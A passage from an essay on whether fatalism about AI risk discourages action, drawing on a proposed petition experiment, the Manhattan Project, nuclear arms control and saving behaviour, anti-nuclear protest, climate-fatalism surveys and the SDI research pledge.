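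Participants could then sign a real petition, or divide a small real donation between alignment research and a campaign for a ban. Suppose 25% of each of the first three groups sign, but only 15% of the fourth. An 80% chance of detecting that the two beliefs reduce signing more together than separately would require about 540 people per group, or 2,160 across the four main groups. If 20% of the fourth group signed, the total required would rise to about 9,060.

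This would not be very expensive. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, or roughly $8 each. At that price, recruitment would cost about $18,000 for the smaller version and $75,000 for the larger.

Engineers would be harder to recruit. About one in ten of the experts Field emailed took part, so at that rate, recruiting 2,160 engineers would mean emailing about 21,000. Researchers could start with machine-learning students instead, and invite them to apply for real vacancies at AI companies, safety groups and campaigns. The students' applications would be better evidence of what they might build than their answers to a questionnaire.

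Researchers would have to avoid deceiving people or leaving them in despair. They could quote real experts who disagree with each other, and let everyone read the opposing view at the end. That would protect participants but make long-term effects difficult to measure, because everyone would have read both views by the end of the first session.

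## What nuclear weapons and climate change show about fatalism

People have lived with the threat of nuclear war since 1945 and with forecasts of dangerous climate change for decades, and some have concluded that nobody can do anything about these threats. Both cases show fatalism over a much longer period than experiments on hopelessness, which could follow participants for a few months at most. The atomic bomb is also the closest precedent for the reasoning of AI founders, because many of the physicists who built it feared that a rival would build it first.

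### Racing a German bomb

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, helped write it. The warning came three years before the United States set up the Manhattan Project.

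Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb, though he did not think a German bomb was likely. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls seeing from the beginning that his reason for coming did not really justify being there. But he couldn't be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, so he unhappily kept working.

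In the decision model, even a small chance of a German bomb was enough to justify building one. Suppose a world where nobody has the bomb is worth 1, one where the Allies get it first is worth 0.9, and one where only Hitler has it is worth 0. Building is then the better choice if the chance of a German bomb is above (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0), or 10%. The pessimistic AI founder had to be 91% sure of a rival because the founder's own AI would probably turn out badly too, but the physicists had little doubt that a bomb would go off only when its owners wanted. The bomb project is therefore good evidence of what people do when they fear a rival, but not of what they do when they think nobody can control the technology.

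*Rotblat Account* describes how Rotblat's reason for working on the atomic bomb disappeared. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

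Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, including many who had joined mainly because of Germany. He learned their reasons from conversations at the time and long afterwards. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists wanted to put off debate until after the first test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was writing some 40 years later and, having left himself, may have judged those who stayed harshly, though he also admitted that he might behave the same way again in a similar war.

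In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. But the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had forbidden Rotblat to discuss his reasons, and the official story was that he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so anyone counting moral resignations in 1945 would have found none. Others may have left with similar excuses and never corrected them, much as disillusioned AI researchers may now take other jobs without saying why.

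Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack, which they had feared, was over, and asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They did not ask the government to stop building the bomb. In a poll of 150 scientists at the same laboratory that month, only three wanted to keep the weapon secret and unused.

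Fear of Germany explains all of Rotblat's work on the bomb, since he left when he thought the danger was over. For most of the others, it was at best the reason they began. Their original fear could still have been sincere, because the war with Japan continued and people can honestly acquire new reasons. But builders who race only because of a rival should slow down when that rival drops out, and these builders did not. Groves had also named the next rival before Germany was out of the race.

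AI companies know more about their competitors than the physicists did, since anyone can try a rival's latest model, so they are less likely to race against a programme that has already stopped. The physicists' decision to keep working after 1944 seems more relevant to them. An AI company also employs curious people, owes its investors a return and can nearly always find another competitor to worry about, so it might well keep building even after the rival that was its reason for building has slowed down. Founders who build only because of a rival could make it harder to carry on in this way by stating in advance what evidence would persuade them to stop.

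### Whether anyone has held back a decisive weapon

The founders of Mechanize argue that nobody can prevent a technology that gives its adopters quick and overwhelming advantages, and they count nuclear weapons as an example. In 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 might have it by 1975, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, while Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began working towards a bomb and gave up. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

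Mechanize could reply that some of these countries had a substitute for their own nuclear weapons, because the United States had promised to defend them. That fits South Korea better than Sweden, which belonged to no alliance at the time. A stronger reply is that governments have been much better at limiting the number of nuclear powers than at preventing the first ones. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949.

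If the first superintelligence would escape its makers' control, an AI treaty that stopped all but one company would fail. But arms control has had to keep governments from acquiring weapons they could control, and a government convinced that it could not control a superintelligence would have less reason to cheat.

Treaties have also worked better where inspectors had something to measure. Making the uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large plants, which inspectors can visit. Germ weapons need much less equipment, and the 1972 convention banning them provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. For now, data centres full of AI chips are more like the uranium and plutonium plants. But better algorithms let developers train equally capable AI with fewer chips, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limits or cover research as well.

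The record contradicts the claim that nobody can restrain a decisive technology, but it includes no example of governments preventing one before anybody had it. Restraint is not permanent either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Some people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe have stopped saving for retirement. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) looked for the same effect across the United States. He took a standard equation for estimating how much Americans save and added a measure of how threatening nuclear war seemed. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they think the danger is greater, and another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. Every test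 indicated that people saved less when the threat seemed greater, and that the effect was large and statistically significant. Slemrod still did not regard the evidence as conclusive.

The editors moved the clock only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, so anything else that rose and fell at about the same times could produce the same pattern. The clock also reflects the views of a few experts, which the savers may not have shared.

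Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, surveyed individuals instead, by telephone in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be spending beyond their income. They also planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The pattern held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

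Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) report in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the analysis covered 431 people, and they call this whole line of evidence tentative and correlational. In a sample of that size, a correlation of about 0.1 would be statistically significant but account for only 1% of the variation between people. The timing also complicates the result, because between the two surveys Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States went into recession, which gave people reasons both to fear war and to run down their savings.

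Gallup polls cited by Russett and Slemrod allow a rough estimate of how large the effect might be. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989, 29% did. If each of these people thought they had a 50% chance of never reaching retirement, they would save a third less than otherwise under the savings rule used earlier for people worried about AI. The fear would then have lowered total saving by about 17% in 1983 and 10% in 1989, so its decline should have raised saving by about 9%. But American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. This doesn't refute Slemrod, because many other things affect saving, but it suggests that they mattered more.

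Medicine offers better evidence that people change their plans when they expect to die early. Chow and colleagues describe an experiment in Malawi in which people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. They also cite research on Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that shortens life to around 60 years. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A student who leaves university because of AI is making a similar decision, but may be leaving to help prevent the danger, whereas nobody can yet prevent Huntington's.

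The nuclear research on saving applies most directly to AI because it concerns the same behaviour. The effect of AI could be stronger, because many people would survive a nuclear war and need their savings, while nobody would survive extinction. But a fall in saving would be poor evidence of despair, as the cases of Soares and Hendrycks showed. Chow and colleagues expect people to save less, pushing up interest rates, whether they foresee extinction or great wealth.

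### Protest or resignation

In the United States, activism against nuclear weapons was roughly strongest when people were most afraid, which suggests that fear did not make them give up. Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how the public lost interest in nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980, even though both superpowers were adding to their arsenals. He attributes this partly to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, which made the danger seem smaller, and partly to the Vietnam War, which occupied protesters.

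Fear of nuclear war and protest against nuclear weapons both returned in the early 1980s. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to call for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The fear may not have caused the protest, since new missiles and hostile speeches could have produced both. The campaign also gave people a simple demand, which fits theories that fear leads to action when people believe they can do something about the threat.

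Protesters were still a small part of the population. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research in 1987 and found that the typical American thought nuclear war would be horrifying, seldom worried about it, and did nothing to prevent it. Activists were more likely to believe that people like them could influence events. That belief may have led them to activism, or they may have gained it by taking part.

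This applies fairly well to the public's response to AI, and it suggests that people who are quiet about AI have not necessarily lost hope. A treaty that addressed a small part of the danger could also make people stop paying attention to the rest.

### Climate fatalism and willingness to act

Climate researchers have measured fatalism itself, which nuclear researchers mostly did not. One team analysed two surveys representing more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. Both were less common among people who believed climate change was unstoppable, and that belief seemed to weaken the link between seeing the danger and acting on it.

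The result fits the prediction that fear without hope leads to inaction. However, "unstoppable" could mean either that no remedy exists or that governments will never use one, which are the climate versions of the impossibility and inevitability beliefs. The surveys also can't show whether the belief or the inaction came first. Nautilus' *You’re More of a Climate Skeptic Than You Think* quotes Adam Aron, a psychologist who studies climate action, on how convenient it is to say, "Oh, it's too late, so I don't need to do anything." Someone who would rather not give up flying has a motive to believe that. An engineer with a well-paid job in AI has a similar motive to believe that nobody can stop AI.

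Other researchers found that some kinds of pessimism are associated with more action. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes how they distinguished "constructive" doubt, such as the belief that most people are unwilling to act, from "fatalistic" doubt, such as the belief that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". They also distinguished constructive hope, that humanity will rise to the occasion, from the hope that nature will take care of everything. In a survey of 1,310 Americans, constructive hope and constructive doubt were both associated with more support for climate policies and more willingness to take actions such as donating to a campaign. Fatalistic doubt and the hope that nature would fix the problem were associated with less support and less willingness to act.

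Constructive doubt is the closest parallel to doubt about AI. Someone who thinks AI companies are unwilling to slow down is pessimistic about people, as the constructive doubters were, and may respond by pressuring the companies. The fatalistic statements were mostly about God and nature, which almost nobody cites as reasons for thinking superintelligence is uncontrollable. Even Yampolskiy, who believes nobody can ever control it, campaigns for a ban.

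Expecting failure is much more common than giving up. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that about six in ten Americans expected the world to do too little to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Among Democrats, who generally support more climate action, the share had risen from 51% in 2022 to 69%. In *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, Ross reports that only 11% to 12% of 1,431 Canadians surveyed in 2025 believed that climate action no longer matters. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* similarly classifies 11.1% of people aged 50 and over in England as aware of the risk but fatalistic.

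Canadians guessed that 42% of their fellow Canadians were climate doomers. If they mistakenly think so many others have given up, they may see less point in acting themselves. The alignment researchers surveyed by AE Studio similarly underestimated their colleagues' optimism. Ross also found that up to 37% of users of the social network Bluesky called themselves doomers, so anyone who judges the public by what they read online could easily overestimate despair. AI pessimists who spend a lot of time on forums may do the same.

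### Testing messages of doom

*I have no future* (2025) argues that doomism produces a despair that undermines action. The largest experiment on the subject supports this only in part. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries either to one of 11 activities meant to encourage climate action or to read a passage of literature. One activity was a message of doom designed to arouse negative emotions. Participants then reported their beliefs, which policies they supported and whether they would share climate information on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

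The doom message increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than anything else tested. But people who received it planted fewer trees than the control group, and it reduced support for climate policies among those who already doubted climate change. In Scientific American, members of the team suggest that enormous stakes can make individual action seem futile.

Participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience rather than because they despaired, since the activities that reduced planting were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each activity took, some of the negative effects remained and five other activities appeared to increase planting. The adjustment was exploratory, so despair is a possible explanation for the reduced planting but not an established one.

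Smaller experiments have not held up well. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated a 2018 study in which a threatening message made young people see more risk and feel readier for activism. They used the same materials on a similar group but could not reproduce those effects. In February 2026, another team published a test of the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations.

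These results should lower expectations for what a single hopeful or bleak article about AI can do. They are weaker evidence about someone who has believed for ten years that alignment is impossible, because a few minutes of reading is very little exposure. Climate change also allows for partial success, which superintelligence may not. Every fraction of a degree of warming that people prevent reduces the harm, so a climate scientist can honestly tell a fatalist that it isn't too late. If the first failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone, the comparable reassurance is that people can still delay building one.

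### Scientists who thought a weapon would not work

Most of this research concerns ordinary people, who cannot build a nuclear weapon or a superintelligence. The Strategic Defense Initiative was a project that many of its potential builders thought was impossible. President Reagan proposed it in 1983 as a system that would shoot down nuclear missiles before they reached the United States. Over the next three years, several thousand American scientists and engineers pledged not to accept money for research on it. They argued that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was not technically feasible, and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

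The scientists who signed the pledge refused funding despite the cold war rivalry with the Soviet Union. Under the decision model, refusing is the right choice for people who think a technology cannot be made to work safely. But many of the scientists also had another reason to refuse, because they opposed Reagan's nuclear policy. The sacrifice was usually small, since most of them could find other funding. An AI researcher who quits a leading company today may give up millions of dollars and may have to leave the most exciting work in the field. The pledge did not stop the programme, because Congress kept funding the research and other scientists took the money.
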